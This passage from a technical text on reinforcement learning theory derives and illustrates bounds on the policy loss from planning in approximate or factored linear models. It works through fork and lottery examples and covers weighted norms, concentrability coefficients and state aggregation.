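When the model is an ordinary MDP, we can also bound the loss using the model's errors in evaluating just two policies, π̂ and the truly optimal policy π*. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) studies this kind of error, the difference between what a single policy earns in the true problem and what it earns in the model. Since π̂ is optimal in the model, its value there is at least as high as that of π*, so its loss in the true problem is at most the sum of the two errors. This argument doesn't carry over to all pseudo-MDPs. With negative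 entries, a better choice in one state can lower the predicted value of another, so the policy that takes the highest-scoring action in every state need not have the highest value in every state.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same split for models estimated from data, where the error for π̂ is much harder to bound than the error for π*. The optimal policy π* does not depend on the data, but the planner chooses π̂ because it has a high value in the estimated model, so it tends to choose actions whose value the data happen to overstate.

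### The fork revisited

In the fork example, action a1 in x1 always leads to x2, but the model assigns this transition a probability of 0.9. The agent takes a2 instead and loses 0.05.

The optimal values of x1, x2 and x3 are 0.9, 1 and 0. Under π̂ they are 0.85, 1 and 0, and U* has the same entries. At all three functions the only prediction error is at x1 under a1, where the model predicts 0.9 instead of 1. K reads x2 and x3, so K(P − DK)V is zero, and

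ε1(V*) = ε1(V^π̂) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

The theorem therefore guarantees a loss of at most 0.18. Using ε2 instead would multiply the same error of 0.1 by 9 for each distance, giving a total bound of 1.8. The ε2 bound is the same whether the error enters once, in the final lookahead, or in every round of planning.

Moving the error to the row for x2, which K uses, reverses the order of ε1 and ε2. The error at V* counts in both parts of ε1, which comes to 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.9. But the model's value for x2 has fallen to 0.53, so a misplaced probability of 0.1 causes a prediction error of only 0.053 at U*. This makes ε2 about 0.47.

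| Row with the error | Actual loss | Guarantee from ε1 | Guarantee from ε2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, action a1 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| x2 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.95 |

Even the smaller guarantee is several times the loss. For the error in x1, part of this gap is easy to close. The distance between U* and V^π̂ depends only on the rows for actions that π̂ takes, because the updates in that half of the proof never use the others. In x1 the policy takes a2, whose row is exact, so this distance is zero and the guarantee drops to 0.09. That is still nearly twice the loss because a2's reward limits how much the agent loses. The model undervalues a1 by 0.09, but the agent loses only the difference between 0.90 and 0.85.

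A large B is harmless if the model is exact at the states K reads. With the row (3, −2) for a1 in x1, B is 5, but it multiplies an error of zero. The prediction error in x1 is now 2, which gives a guarantee of 3.6, although the agent chooses correctly. The ε2 guarantee is 36.

### Errors in the rewards

So far the model has used the true rewards. If it uses approximate rewards r̂, the difference r − r̂ joins the error in the transitions. For a value function V, define the one-step error

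e(V) = r − r̂ + γ(P − DK)V,

which again has one entry for every state and action. Repeating the proof with e(V) in place of γ(P − DK)V gives

ε1(V) = ‖e(V)‖ + (Bγ/(1 − γ)) ‖Ke(V)‖ and ε2 = ‖e(U*)‖ / (1 − γ),

where U* is now the expanded solution of the model with rewards r̂. If the transitions are exact and every reward is off by at most 0.01, then at γ = 0.9 each distance is at most 0.1 and the policy loses at most 0.2.

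Keeping the reward and transition errors inside one norm helps because they can cancel. Suppose the fork model gives a1 in x1 a reward of 0.09 instead of 0. The score of a1 rises from 0.81 to 0.90, its true value, so the one-step error is zero and the agent chooses correctly. A bound that adds the sizes of the two errors would count 0.18 for each distance. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* (2024) gives bounds with separate terms for costs and transitions. These are easier to use when the two parts of the model come from different data or different methods. Bozkurt and colleagues instead rescale and shift the costs to trade a mismatch in the costs against a mismatch in the transitions.

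### A case where the bound is almost exact

The guarantees in the fork are loose, but Ávila Pires and Szepesvári show that no smaller constant would do in general. They construct a fork in which one can choose the size of the guarantee and make the loss as close to it as one likes. The following numbers are for γ = 0.9, a guarantee of 10 and a loss 10 percent below it.

State x2 gives a reward of about 0.53 at every step forever, and x3 gives about −0.53, so their true values are 5.28 and −5.28. In x1, action a1 gives a reward of −0.25 and leads to x2, while a2 gives 0.25 and leads to x3. The true value of a1 is −0.25 + 0.9 × 5.28 = 4.5 and the true value of a2 is −4.5, so choosing a2 loses 9.

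K reads x2 and x3, but the model swaps their transitions, so in the model x2 always leads to x3 and x3 always leads to x2. The process then alternates between a good state and a bad one, which makes the two almost equally valuable. The compressed solution is about 0.28 for x2 and −0.28 for x3.

For action a1 in x1, D has the row (−1, 0), so the predicted next value is minus the value of x2, or −0.28. For a2 the row is (0, −1), so the prediction is 0.28. The model's scores are then −0.5 for a1 and 0.5 for a2, so the agent takes a2.

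The largest prediction error at U* is 0.28 − (−0.28), or about 0.56, and multiplying it by 18 gives 10. At V* the same model's prediction error is 10.6, which would make ε1 equal to 95. The model looks fairly accurate at its own value function because it assigns x2 and x3 such similar values that confusing the two states hardly changes a prediction.

The example also works without negative entries. Since the compressed values of x2 and x3 are negatives of each other, the row (−1, 0) gives the same prediction as (0, 1), and (0, −1) the same as (1, 0). Replacing the negative rows with these equivalents gives an ordinary MDP with the same solution, policy and prediction error at U*. Whitt's bound is therefore just as tight for models whose entries are probabilities.

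Changing the rewards in x1 can bring the loss closer to 10, and it also brings the model's scores for the two actions closer together. In the limit the scores tie, and the agent loses either 10 or nothing, depending on how it breaks the tie. Any better guarantee must therefore use more information than the prediction error at U* and the discount factor, though this does not mean that a typical model loses close to the maximum the guarantee allows.

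### An accurate value function is not enough

A policy planned in a compressed model can be bad even when the model's value function equals V*. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári construct such a case. They also list several papers on kernel-based methods, including work by Barreto and colleagues, that bound the distance between these two value functions instead of the policy error.

Let γ be 0.9 again. State x2 gives a reward of 1.11 at every step forever, and x3 gives −1.11, so their values are 11.11 and −11.11. In x1, action a1 gives no reward and leads to x2, for a total value of 10. Action a2 gives a reward of 10 and leads to x3, for a total value of 10 − 10 = 0.

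K uses only x2, so the compressed space has one dimension. D's entries are 1 for x2, −1 for x3 and 0 for x1 under both actions. Planning finds the correct value of x2, 11.11, and the prediction for x3, −11.11, is also correct. In x1, the model predicts a next value of zero for both actions, so their scores equal their immediate rewards, 0 for a1 and 10 for a2.

The larger score is 10, which equals V*(x1), so U* equals V* in all three states. But the action that scores 10 is a2, whose true value is 0, so the agent takes a2 and loses 10.

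The theorem's guarantee does reflect the problem, because its prediction errors cover each action separately. For both actions in x1, the model's prediction of the next value is off by 11.11. Since K doesn't use x1 and the row for x2 is exact, ε1 is 10 for each distance and the guarantee is 20.

Splitting the loss V* − V^π̂ at U* shows how the three forks differ. V* − U* is how much the model underestimates the state's optimal value, and U* − V^π̂ is how much it overestimates the value of the policy planned in it.

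| Example | V*(x1) | U*(x1) | V^π̂(x1) | Loss | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fork | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| States x2 and x3 swapped | 4.5 | 0.5 | −4.5 | 9 | 10 |
| Exact value function | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

An ordinary MDP can fail in the same way. If both actions in x1 give the same reward and the model swaps their destinations, every state still gets its correct value, but the policy planned in the model takes the wrong action in x1. The swap doesn't change the values because the maximum over actions depends only on the best score, not on which action achieves it.

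### What closeness to V* can guarantee

Closeness to V* does suffice if the agent uses the true transitions for its final lookahead. Singh and Yee (1994) proved in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that the loss is then at most 2γη/(1 − γ), where η is the largest error in the value function. In the last example, an agent that combined U* with knowledge of where a1 and a2 lead would choose a1. In the original fork, lookahead with the true transitions and U* also corrects the mistake, giving a1 a score of 0.90.

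If a simulator is available, the agent can plan with the compressed model and then use the simulator, instead of D, to estimate the next value for each action in its current state. Each decision then requires extra samples, and the remaining loss depends on how far U* is from V*. This does not help in the fork example when the error is in the row for x2, because U* undervalues x2 so much that the agent takes a2 even with the true lookahead.

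An agent that doesn't know the true transitions needs accurate values for actions, not just for states. If an approximation Q̂ is within η of Q* for every state and action, the same argument as for value functions gives a total loss of at most 2η/(1 − γ). Singh and Yee proved this bound in the same 1994 note, as an extension to Q-learning, which learns action values without a model. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári later wrote that they could not find a bound of this kind in the literature, and derived one with the larger constant 2(1 + γ)/(1 − γ).

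One could use this result to bound the loss of π̂ in two stages, first showing that the model's action values are close to Q* and then converting this into a bound on the policy, but each stage can contribute a factor of 1/(1 − γ). An earlier theorem of Yao and colleagues has the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)², which is 180 at γ = 0.9 and 19,800 at γ = 0.99. Comparing both V* and V^π̂ directly with U* avoids the second stage, so the factor in front of the prediction error is 2γ/(1 − γ), which is 18 at γ = 0.9 and 198 at γ = 0.99.

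### The second factor of 1/(1 − γ)

The bound can grow faster than 1/(1 − γ), even though that factor appears only once in the formula. The prediction error is an error in a value, and values can also grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

The original fork shows the effect if we raise γ from 0.9 to 0.99 and keep the rewards and transition probabilities the same. The value of x2 rises from 1 to 10, so a misplaced probability of 0.1 causes a prediction error of 1 instead of 0.1. The guarantee from ε1 rises from 0.18 to 1.98, roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). The guarantee from ε2 rises from 1.8 to 198, roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)², although no state is worth more than 10. The actual loss falls to zero because a1 is now so much better than a2 that the error no longer affects the choice.

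Bounds that measure the error in the transition probabilities themselves show both factors openly. The best-known is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to study exploration. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's rewards are off by at most ε_R, and the absolute errors in any row of transition probabilities sum to at most ε_T. In the form that Lobel and Parr give, the value of any fixed policy in the model differs from its true value by at most

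ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

Errors in the rewards are thus multiplied by one factor of 1/(1 − γ), and errors in the transitions by two. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward errors are less serious. The transition term also agrees with Whitt's bound. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the prediction error for any value function is at most ε_T/(2(1 − γ)). Substituting this into Whitt's bound gives exactly twice the transition term above, once for each of the two policies.

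Lobel and Parr show that the squared factor overstates the damage when ε_T is large compared with 1 − γ. The usual proof lets the model misplace a further share of the probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track the overlap instead, meaning the probability that the true process and the model still assign to the same states. In each step at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives. With exact rewards, the error in a policy's value is then at most

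1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the model misplaces 1 percent of the probability in each row, so that ε_T is 0.02. The simulation lemma then bounds the error in a policy's value by 99, when the value itself cannot exceed 100. The new bound is 49.7, and no smaller bound in terms of these quantities is possible. The worst case is a state that gives a reward of 1 forever, while in the model it has a 1 percent chance at each step of moving to a state worth nothing. Misplacing 1 percent of the probability can therefore halve the value of a policy. The fork with the error in the row for x2 is the same case with smaller rewards. The bound on the loss of π̂ is twice as large, 99.5 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees almost nothing.

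The second factor isn't always present. If the rows of both P and the model sum to one, adding a constant to every value leaves the prediction error unchanged, so only differences between values matter. In the rover problem, the sun is worth 1 more than the shade at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, because a rover in the shade can reach the sun in one step. Suppose a model gives this move a success rate of 0.9 instead of 1. Its prediction error at its own value function is about 0.11 for both discount factors, and Whitt's bound rises from about 2 at γ = 0.9 to about 22 at γ = 0.99, roughly a fifth of the largest possible value in each case. In the fork, by contrast, an agent that ends up in x3 can never leave, so the reward lost by being in the wrong state grows with the horizon. If the rows of DK don't sum to one, even a constant shift in the values can create a prediction error, and the second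 factor may return.

Ávila Pires and Szepesvári leave open whether a suitable choice of K can remove the second factor in general. They point to one known case, a form of state aggregation whose averaging weights depend on the resulting policy. Van Roy analyses this case in *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration*.

Choosing a smaller γ for planning would tighten all these guarantees, but it also changes how the loss is measured. Singh and Yee warn that a small loss in discounted reward need not mean that the agent nearly succeeds at its task. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away. At γ = 0.9, the best policy is worth about 0.005 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much. At γ = 0.99, it loses about 0.6.

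## Does the model have to be accurate in every state?

The supremum-norm theorem bounds the loss in the worst state, even if the agent never visits it. Adding a start state x0 to the original fork shows how strict this is. In x0 the agent can stay, which gives a reward of 1 at every step and is worth 10 in total, or move to x1 for no reward. K now reads all four states. The model is exact except in the row for a1 in x1, which again gives x2 a probability of 0.9 instead of 1.

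The state x1 is worth at most 0.9, so the optimal policy and the model policy both stay in x0, and an agent that starts there loses nothing. But in x1 the model policy would still take a2 and lose 0.05, so its policy error in the supremum norm is 0.05. The theorem's guarantee is 1.8, because K now uses the faulty row. With the other fork, in which the model swaps x2 and x3, the loss in x1 is 9 and the loss from x0 is still zero. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári use this construction to prove that the policy error can be arbitrarily large in the supremum norm and still be zero on average over the states the two policies visit.

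An error in a state that good policies avoid can still do harm if it makes the state look too attractive. If the model's value for x1 were more than 11.1, the agent would leave x0 and lose more than 9.

### Weighted supremum norms

One way to relax the supremum norm is to divide the error in each state by a positive weight w(x):

‖f‖_w = max over x of |f(x)| / w(x).

If ‖f‖_w is 0.1, the error is at most 0.1 where the weight is 1 and at most 10 where the weight is 100. De Farias and Van Roy (2003), in *The Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, motivate such norms with a queue in which x waiting jobs cost x² per step. They approximate the value function by a constant plus a multiple of x², but the true function also has a linear term cx. The error then grows with the queue and reaches 999|c| at 999 jobs. With the weight x² + 20, which they would use at γ = 0.9, the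 weighted error is at most 0.112|c| for any queue length.

In some problems the supremum norm gives no information. Bozkurt and colleagues consider linear systems with quadratic costs, where the loss from a slightly wrong policy typically grows with the square of the distance from the origin. The supremum of this loss over all states is then infinite, but its weighted norm can still be finite.

Planning theory needs more than a finite norm, because the update must also remain a contraction. Suppose two value functions differ by at most d·w(y) in every state y. Their expected next values from x then differ by at most d times the expected weight of the next state. So the update is a contraction if, for every state x and action a,

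γ Σ P(y|x,a) w(y) ≤ β w(x), with β below 1.

De Farias and Van Roy call a weight function with this property a Lyapunov function because the condition resembles the one in Lyapunov's method for proving that a dynamical system is stable. MIT's *Lecture Note 17* (2004) gives a short proof that the contraction factor is β.

For example, suppose a chain has states 0, 1, 2, …, and each step moves up one state with probability 0.2 and down one with probability 0.8, except that in state 0 the chain stays put instead of moving down. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the weight of state x is w(x) = 1.2^x. From any state above 0, the expected weight of the next state is 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8/1.2 = 0.907 times the current weight, or 0.816 after discounting. From state 0, it is 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 = 1.04 times the current weight, or 0.936 after discounting. The contraction factor is the larger discounted value,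 0.936. With these weights, an error in state 20 counts 1/38 as much as an error in state 0.

Steeper weights discount remote states more but weaken the contraction:

| Weight | Contraction factor β | 1/(1 − β) | Share of an error in state 20 that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | all of it |
| 1.2^x | 0.936 | 15.6 | 1/38 |
| 1.5^x | 0.99 | 100 | 1/3,325 |

The condition has to hold for every action, including bad ones. If one action moved the chain up with probability 0.8, the factor for the weight 1.2^x would rise to 1.044 and the contraction would be lost. The same problem arises in the fork, where one action in x0 leads straight to x1. The weight of x1 can therefore be at most 1.11 times that of x0, so the norm can hardly discount x1, even though no sensible agent enters it.

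Bozkurt and colleagues relax this requirement by imposing the stability condition only on the optimal policies of the true problem and of the model, and on the policies that look one step ahead in either one using the other's value function. In the fork, all of these policies stay in x0, so the weight of x1 can be as large as one likes. As it grows, the bound on the loss from x0 shrinks towards zero.

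### The policy bound with weights

For factored linear models, Ávila Pires and Szepesvári use one weight function w on the states and another, η, on the k entries of a short vector. The first must satisfy the Lyapunov condition for the true transitions, with factor β. The second must satisfy it for the absolute values of the entries of KD, with a factor α below 1. Then

‖V* − V^π̂‖_w ≤ ε(V*) + ε(V^π̂),

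where ε(V) is the smaller of

ε1(V) = γ‖(P − DK)V‖_w + (Bγ²/(1 − α)) ‖K(P − DK)V‖_η

and

ε2 = (γ/(1 − β)) ‖(P − DK)U*‖_w.

B again measures how much D can enlarge a short vector, now relative to the two weights. If all weights are 1, this is the supremum-norm theorem.

Suppose several actions with different rewards all move the chain as described, and the model's prediction at U* is off by 1 in state 20 and exact everywhere else. Without weights, the ε2 bound on the loss is 18 in every state. Using the weights w(x) = 1.2^x makes the bound much smaller near the bottom of the chain (0.73 in state 0) but larger far up (28 in state 20).

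### Averages over states

A weight of 38 for state 20 is still cautious. In the long run, the chain spends only about one step in a trillion in state 20 or above. To make errors count in proportion to how often they matter, one can average them over a probability distribution μ on the states:

‖f‖_μ = (Σ μ(x)|f(x)|^p)^(1/p), for some p of at least 1.

This is the L^p(μ) norm. For p = 1 it is the average size of f, and for p = 2 the root-mean-square. If an agent starts in x0 with probability 0.99 and in the fork where it loses 9 with probability 0.01, its loss is 0.09 in the L^1(μ) norm, 0.9 in the L^2(μ) norm and 9 in the supremum norm.

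Measuring error as an average also matches how learning algorithms fit their data. Munos (2003), in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, argues that maximum-norm bounds have limited practical use because methods such as linear regression minimise a squared error averaged over the data. Szepesvari and Munos (2005), in *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, write that requiring good accuracy over the whole state space is "both unrealistic and unnecessary".

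The Bellman update need not be a contraction in an averaged norm. Suppose there are 100 states, μ gives each the same probability, and every state leads to state 1. Two value functions that differ by 1 in state 1 and agree elsewhere are 0.01 apart on average. After one update with γ = 0.9, they differ by 0.9 in every state, so the average distance is 90 times as large. It grows because every updated value depends on state 1, which has only 1% of the weight under μ.

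A concentrability coefficient measures how bad this can get. Let d^π be the discounted visit distribution of a policy π, in which a visit at step t counts (1 − γ)γ^t. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines the coefficient as

C^π = max over s and a of d^π(s,a) / μ_D(s,a),

where μ_D is the distribution of the data. An average error of e over the data is then an average error of at most C^π·e over the policy's visits. If the data cover 100 states evenly and the policy spends half its discounted time in one of them, the coefficient is 50, leaving actions aside.

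Ávila Pires and Szepesvári use a version that depends only on the model policy π̂. For p = 1, it is the largest ratio between the visit distribution of π̂, when it starts from μ, and the distribution ξ over which one measures the model's errors. With C for this coefficient, their theorem is

‖V* − V^π̂‖_μ ≤ ε1(V*) + min(ε1(V^π̂), ε2),

where

ε1(V) = γ‖(P − DK)V‖_μ + (Bγ²/(1 − γ)) ‖K(P − DK)V‖_η

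and

ε2 = C(γ/(1 − γ)) ‖(P − DK)U*‖_ξ.

The theorem assumes that KD does not increase distances in the η-weighted supremum norm. The averages use the largest error over all actions in each state, so a bad prediction for an action the agent never takes can still increase them.

The coefficient C appears in ε2 because π̂ can encounter the model's errors at every step, in any state it reaches. It does not appear in ε1 because that bound averages over μ for only one step of lookahead. Later steps take place in the compressed space, where the theorem uses the largest error instead of an average. So ε1 can be small even if C is infinite.

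### Errors along the paths of two policies

For the fork with the start state, let both μ and ξ put all their probability on x0. The model is exact there and π̂ never leaves x0, so ε2 is zero. But the theorem bounds the distance between V* and U* only by using ε1. K uses the faulty row in x1, so ε1(V*) is 0.81. The resulting bound on the policy's loss is therefore 0.81, although its actual loss is zero.

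A different argument closes this gap. Start with the distance between U* and V^π̂. At each step, the model overestimates the expected next value for π̂'s action by some amount, possibly negative. Adding up these amounts along the path of π̂, with discounting, gives exactly U* − V^π̂. The same sum of underestimates along the path of the optimal policy π* gives an upper bound on V* − U*, because U* is at least as large as the model's score for π*'s action. In *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Xie and Jiang (2020) prove such a bound for the greedy policy of any action-value function. If we insert the model's scores r + γDu*, it becomes

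average loss ≤ (γ/(1 − γ)) × [average of (P − DK)U* over the visits of π* + average of (DK − P)U* over the visits of π̂].

In the fork, both averages are zero, so the bound is exact. The bound also shows that the harmful errors are underestimates along the path of the optimal policy π* and overestimates along the path of the model policy π̂. Errors of opposite sign along the same path can cancel, so the model needs to be accurate only on average, and only along the paths of these two policies. This result is hard to use because nobody knows π* beforehand, and π̂ depends on the model.

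### Linear and dynamic programming

Other approximate planning methods have the same difficulty. Approximate linear programming, which de Farias and Van Roy analyse, represents the value function as a weighted sum of a few chosen basis functions. When the problem is stated with rewards instead of costs, the method minimises the average of V under a state distribution c, over all such sums V that satisfy V ≥ TV in every state. This constraint guarantees that V is at least V*.

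If no sum of basis functions equals V*, c determines where the approximation is good. De Farias and Van Roy bound the average loss of the resulting greedy policy by 1/(1 − γ) times the average approximation error over the states the policy visits. Ideally, c would match how often the policy visits each state, but the policy depends on c. They suggest solving the program several times and adjusting c in between, or guessing c from the structure of the problem. For a stable queue, a reasonable guess is a distribution that falls geometrically with the number of jobs.

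The program also has one constraint for every state-action pair. A large problem has too many to list, so in practice one samples them. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári object that the ideal sampling distribution depends on quantities that would practically reveal the optimal policy. De Farias and Van Roy's main error bound also requires a suitable Lyapunov function among the sums of basis functions. *Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2009) proposes a variant that in effect optimises over all such functions.

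Approximate dynamic programming instead repeats the Bellman update and fits a function to each result, adding a new error every round. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) bounds the loss of the final policy by averaged errors, multiplied by 2γ/(1 − γ)² and a power of a concentrability coefficient. The effect of early errors fades exponentially, so Farahmand et al. recommend using more samples in later rounds.

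Their coefficient still takes the worst case over policies, but it replaces the largest ratio of visits to data with a root-mean-square ratio. If a policy drifts to one end of a chain of N states and the data are spread evenly, the largest ratio approaches N, while the root-mean-square ratio approaches √N. For 1,000 states, these limits are 1,000 and about 32.

The error bound for a factored linear model doesn't have the second factor of 1/(1 − γ) in front of the error. Xie and Jiang attribute this factor to the iterative method, which doesn't control how far its final function is from satisfying the Bellman equation. Planning with a factored model can compute u* to any precision, so only the model's error remains.

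### Is the bound insensitive to distribution mismatch?

Ávila Pires and Szepesvári describe their bounds as "insensitive to measure mismatch", unlike those for the other two approaches. This is true of the formula for ε1, which contains no ratio of distributions, but it does not imply that one can plan well with a model learned from the wrong data.

The compressed error is still a supremum, so every state that K uses counts, however rarely the agent visits it. The weights η help only with states that are hard to reach under every action. But requiring accuracy at the states K uses is much less demanding than requiring it everywhere, and with a simulator one could test the model's predictions at each of them.

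Mistakes in other states can also enter through V^π̂. Suppose x0 now has only one action, which leads to the fork x1 and gives zero reward. K uses only the values of x2 and x3, and D predicts the next value from x0 as 0.9 times the value of x2. This is correct for V*, since V*(x1) = 0.9. With μ concentrated on x0, ε1(V*) is zero, and the faulty row for a1 in x1 does not appear in any term of the bound.

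The agent still takes a2 when it reaches x1, losing 0.05 in value there and 0.045 from x0. Under π̂ the true value of x1 is 0.85, but the model's prediction from x0 is still 0.9, so ε1(V^π̂) is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the bound equals the loss from x0. But computing the bound requires knowing how π̂ behaves in x1, even though μ gives x1 no weight and K does not use it.

Distribution mismatch also matters when fitting the model. Regression on data from ξ makes the error small on average over ξ, but ε1 is small only if the error is small on average over μ. If some states are 100 times as common under μ as in the data, the root-mean-square error can be 10 times as large under μ. Requiring the data to cover μ is still milder than requiring a small C, because it compares the data only with μ and not with all the states π̂ may visit later. However, the data must also determine the model's predictions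 for every action in each state that K uses.

### Coverage when the model is linear

A linear model can make predictions for states that are not in the data. Suppose d numbers, called features, describe each state and action, and each row of D is a linear function of these features. Then every sample helps determine all the rows, so the data have to cover the directions in feature space instead of the individual states. *A Tutorial* (2025) calls this feature coverage and measures it by the smallest eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix. This eigenvalue is close to zero if some direction is almost missing from the data.

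Whether feature coverage is enough depends on what is linear in the features. According to *A Tutorial*, it is enough for ordinary supervised learning if the target function is linear. It is not enough for reinforcement learning, even if the value function of every policy is linear, because no method can guarantee a good policy from an amount of data polynomial in d and the horizon. If the transition probabilities themselves are linear in known features, data that cover a single good policy are enough.

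Methods for this case plan pessimistically by lowering the estimated value of actions that the data cover poorly. This counteracts the planner's tendency to pick actions whose value the model overestimates. Fitted Q-iteration, as presented in Jamieson's lecture, has no such correction. The lecture assumes that the data cover every policy, because the proof uses both the states that π* visits and those that π̂ visits.

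For a fixed policy, a recent result connects coverage directly to the compressed model. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, study how accurately one can estimate a policy's return from data that another policy collected, if the policy's action-value function is linear in the features. The standard least-squares estimate implicitly uses a d × d matrix that predicts the next features from the current ones. It plays the same role as KD. Starting from the average features at the first step, one applies this matrix repeatedly and takes the discounted average v of the results. The coverage coefficient is

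C = vᵀΣ⁻¹v,

where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data and φ is the feature vector. For n samples, the leading term of their error bound is proportional to √(C/n).

When the features only record which group a state and action belong to, C is the sum over groups of (share of visits in the model)² / (share of the data). Suppose there are two groups and, in the compressed model, the policy spends half its discounted time in each. If the data are evenly split, C is 1. If only 1 percent of the data come from the second group, C is about 25, and reaching the same accuracy takes about 25 times as many samples. Because C depends on visits in the compressed model, which can differ from visits in the true problem, it can be estimated from the same data as the model.

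This result covers one policy chosen in advance, whereas a planner chooses π̂ after seeing the data. It also assumes that the linear form is exact. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, reports that existing guarantees for learning policies from fixed data make assumptions of this kind, and lists the case where the assumed form is wrong as an open problem. In that case, which includes most factored linear models, the error comes from the limits of the model class, the finite sample and the gaps in coverage, and sharp results on how these combine are lacking. If the data also come from an earlier version of the environment, the change in the environment adds another error. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) treats this error alongside coverage for models that combine known transition models with unknown weights.

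## What goes wrong when the compression averages over states?

The policy bounds so far assume that K returns the values of single states. Many natural compressions average over states instead, as in the four-state aggregation example, where averaging made DK exact. But with several actions, averaging can lead the planner to a bad policy even when DK is exact.

### Averages and maxima

Ávila Pires and Szepesvári assume that K commutes with taking maxima. For any two value functions U and V,

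K max(U, V) = max(KU, KV),

where max keeps the larger of two numbers in each state on the left and in each position of the short vector on the right. They call such a map a join-homomorphism, because "join" is the term for a maximum in lattice theory.

A map that reads values from single states gives the same result whether we take the maximum before or after applying it, but averaging over states can give different results. Let U be 1 in x1 and 0 in x2, and let V be 0 in x1 and 1 in x2. The maximum of U and V is 1 in both states, so its average is 1. But U and V each have an average of 0.5, so the maximum of their averages is 0.5.

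A similar calculation shows that a linear map qualifies only if each entry of the short vector is the value of a single state times a non-negative constant. Each entry is a weighted sum of state values, with weights k₁, k₂ and so on. Let U be 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, and let V be 1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere. Their maximum equals their sum, so the left-hand side is k₁ + k₂, while the right-hand side is the larger of k₁ and k₂. Replacing V with the zero function shows that k₁ cannot be negative, and the same holds for every other weight. The two sides are therefore equal only if k₁ or k₂ is zero. This applies to every pair of states, so at most one weight is positive.

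Hard aggregation satisfies the condition if K uses one representative state per group, but not if K averages over the group. The factors in Barreto and colleagues' stochastic factorisation have probability distributions as rows, and they generally violate the condition too.

### An exact model that picks the wrong action

Let γ be 0.9. States x1 and x2 form a lottery in which every action leads to x1 or x2 with equal probability. Action a gives a reward of 1 in x1 and 0 in x2, and action b gives 0 in x1 and 1 in x2. An agent that knows which state it is in can get a reward of 1 at every step, so both states have an optimal value of 10. A safe state x3 gives a reward of 0.7 at every step forever, so its value is 7. In the start state x0, the agent gets no reward and chooses between action a, which enters the lottery, and action b, which moves to x3. Action a has a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and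 action b has a value of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3.

Two compressed dimensions are enough to describe the transitions exactly. The first entry of KV is the average of V(x1) and V(x2), and the second is V(x3). Each row of D is (1, 0) if the action leads to the lottery and (0, 1) if it leads to the safe state, so DK equals P.

The compressed update applies K to the scores of each action and then keeps the larger result. In the lottery, both actions pay 0.5 on average, so the update for the first entry is

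u₁ ← max(0.5 + 0.9u₁, 0.5 + 0.9u₁) = 0.5 + 0.9u₁,

which converges to 5. The second entry converges to the correct value of 7. In x0, the lottery therefore scores 4.5 and the safe state 6.3. The agent chooses safety and loses 2.7.

The error arises because the planner in the small MDP with transition table KD has to pick an action for the lottery as a whole, before the draw decides between x1 and x2. The real agent picks its action after the draw, and seeing the state first accounts for the difference between 5 and 10.

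The model policy does use this information. In x1, its one-step lookahead gives 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 for a and 4.5 for b, so it takes a. In x2, it takes b for the same reason. If someone placed this agent in the lottery, it would act optimally and earn 10. It stays out because the planner computed the lottery's value for an agent that cannot tell the two states apart.

A larger lottery makes the underestimate worse. With ten equally likely states and ten actions that each pay 1 in a different state, every action pays 0.1 on average, so the planner values the lottery at 1 instead of 10.

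A model with the wrong transition probabilities can do better here. Suppose K uses only x1, so that DK puts all of the lottery's probability on x1. The update becomes u₁ ← 1 + 0.9u₁, which converges to the correct value of 10, and the agent enters the lottery. Because x1 and x2 have the same optimal value, the error in the transition probabilities does not affect any prediction at V*.

### Two orders of averaging and maximising

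The planner can avoid the problem by choosing the best action in each underlying state before it averages. This gives two possible updates for the short vector:

- average first: u ← max over a of K(r^a + γD^a u)
- maximise first: u ← K max over a of (r^a + γD^a u)

If K selects single states instead of averaging over them, the two updates are identical. In the lottery, the best action in each state has reward 1, so the maximise-first update is u₁ ← 1 + 0.9u₁, which converges to u₁ = 10.

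Maximising first is exact whenever P = DK. Recall that L is the lookahead step that turns a short vector into a value function, so the maximise-first update is KL. Applying it n times to a short vector u gives

KLKL…KLu = K(LK)ⁿ⁻¹(Lu).

When P = DK, LK is ordinary value iteration in the true problem, so the right-hand side converges to KV* from any starting vector, whether or not KD passes the row-sum test. One more lookahead step turns KV* into V*, so the resulting policy is optimal.

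If DK only approximates P, the fixed point u of KL still gives a fixed point U = Lu of LK. The proof of Whitt's bound then applies as before, so the policy loses at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest prediction error at U, whether or not K averages. The commuting condition is needed only for planners that average first.

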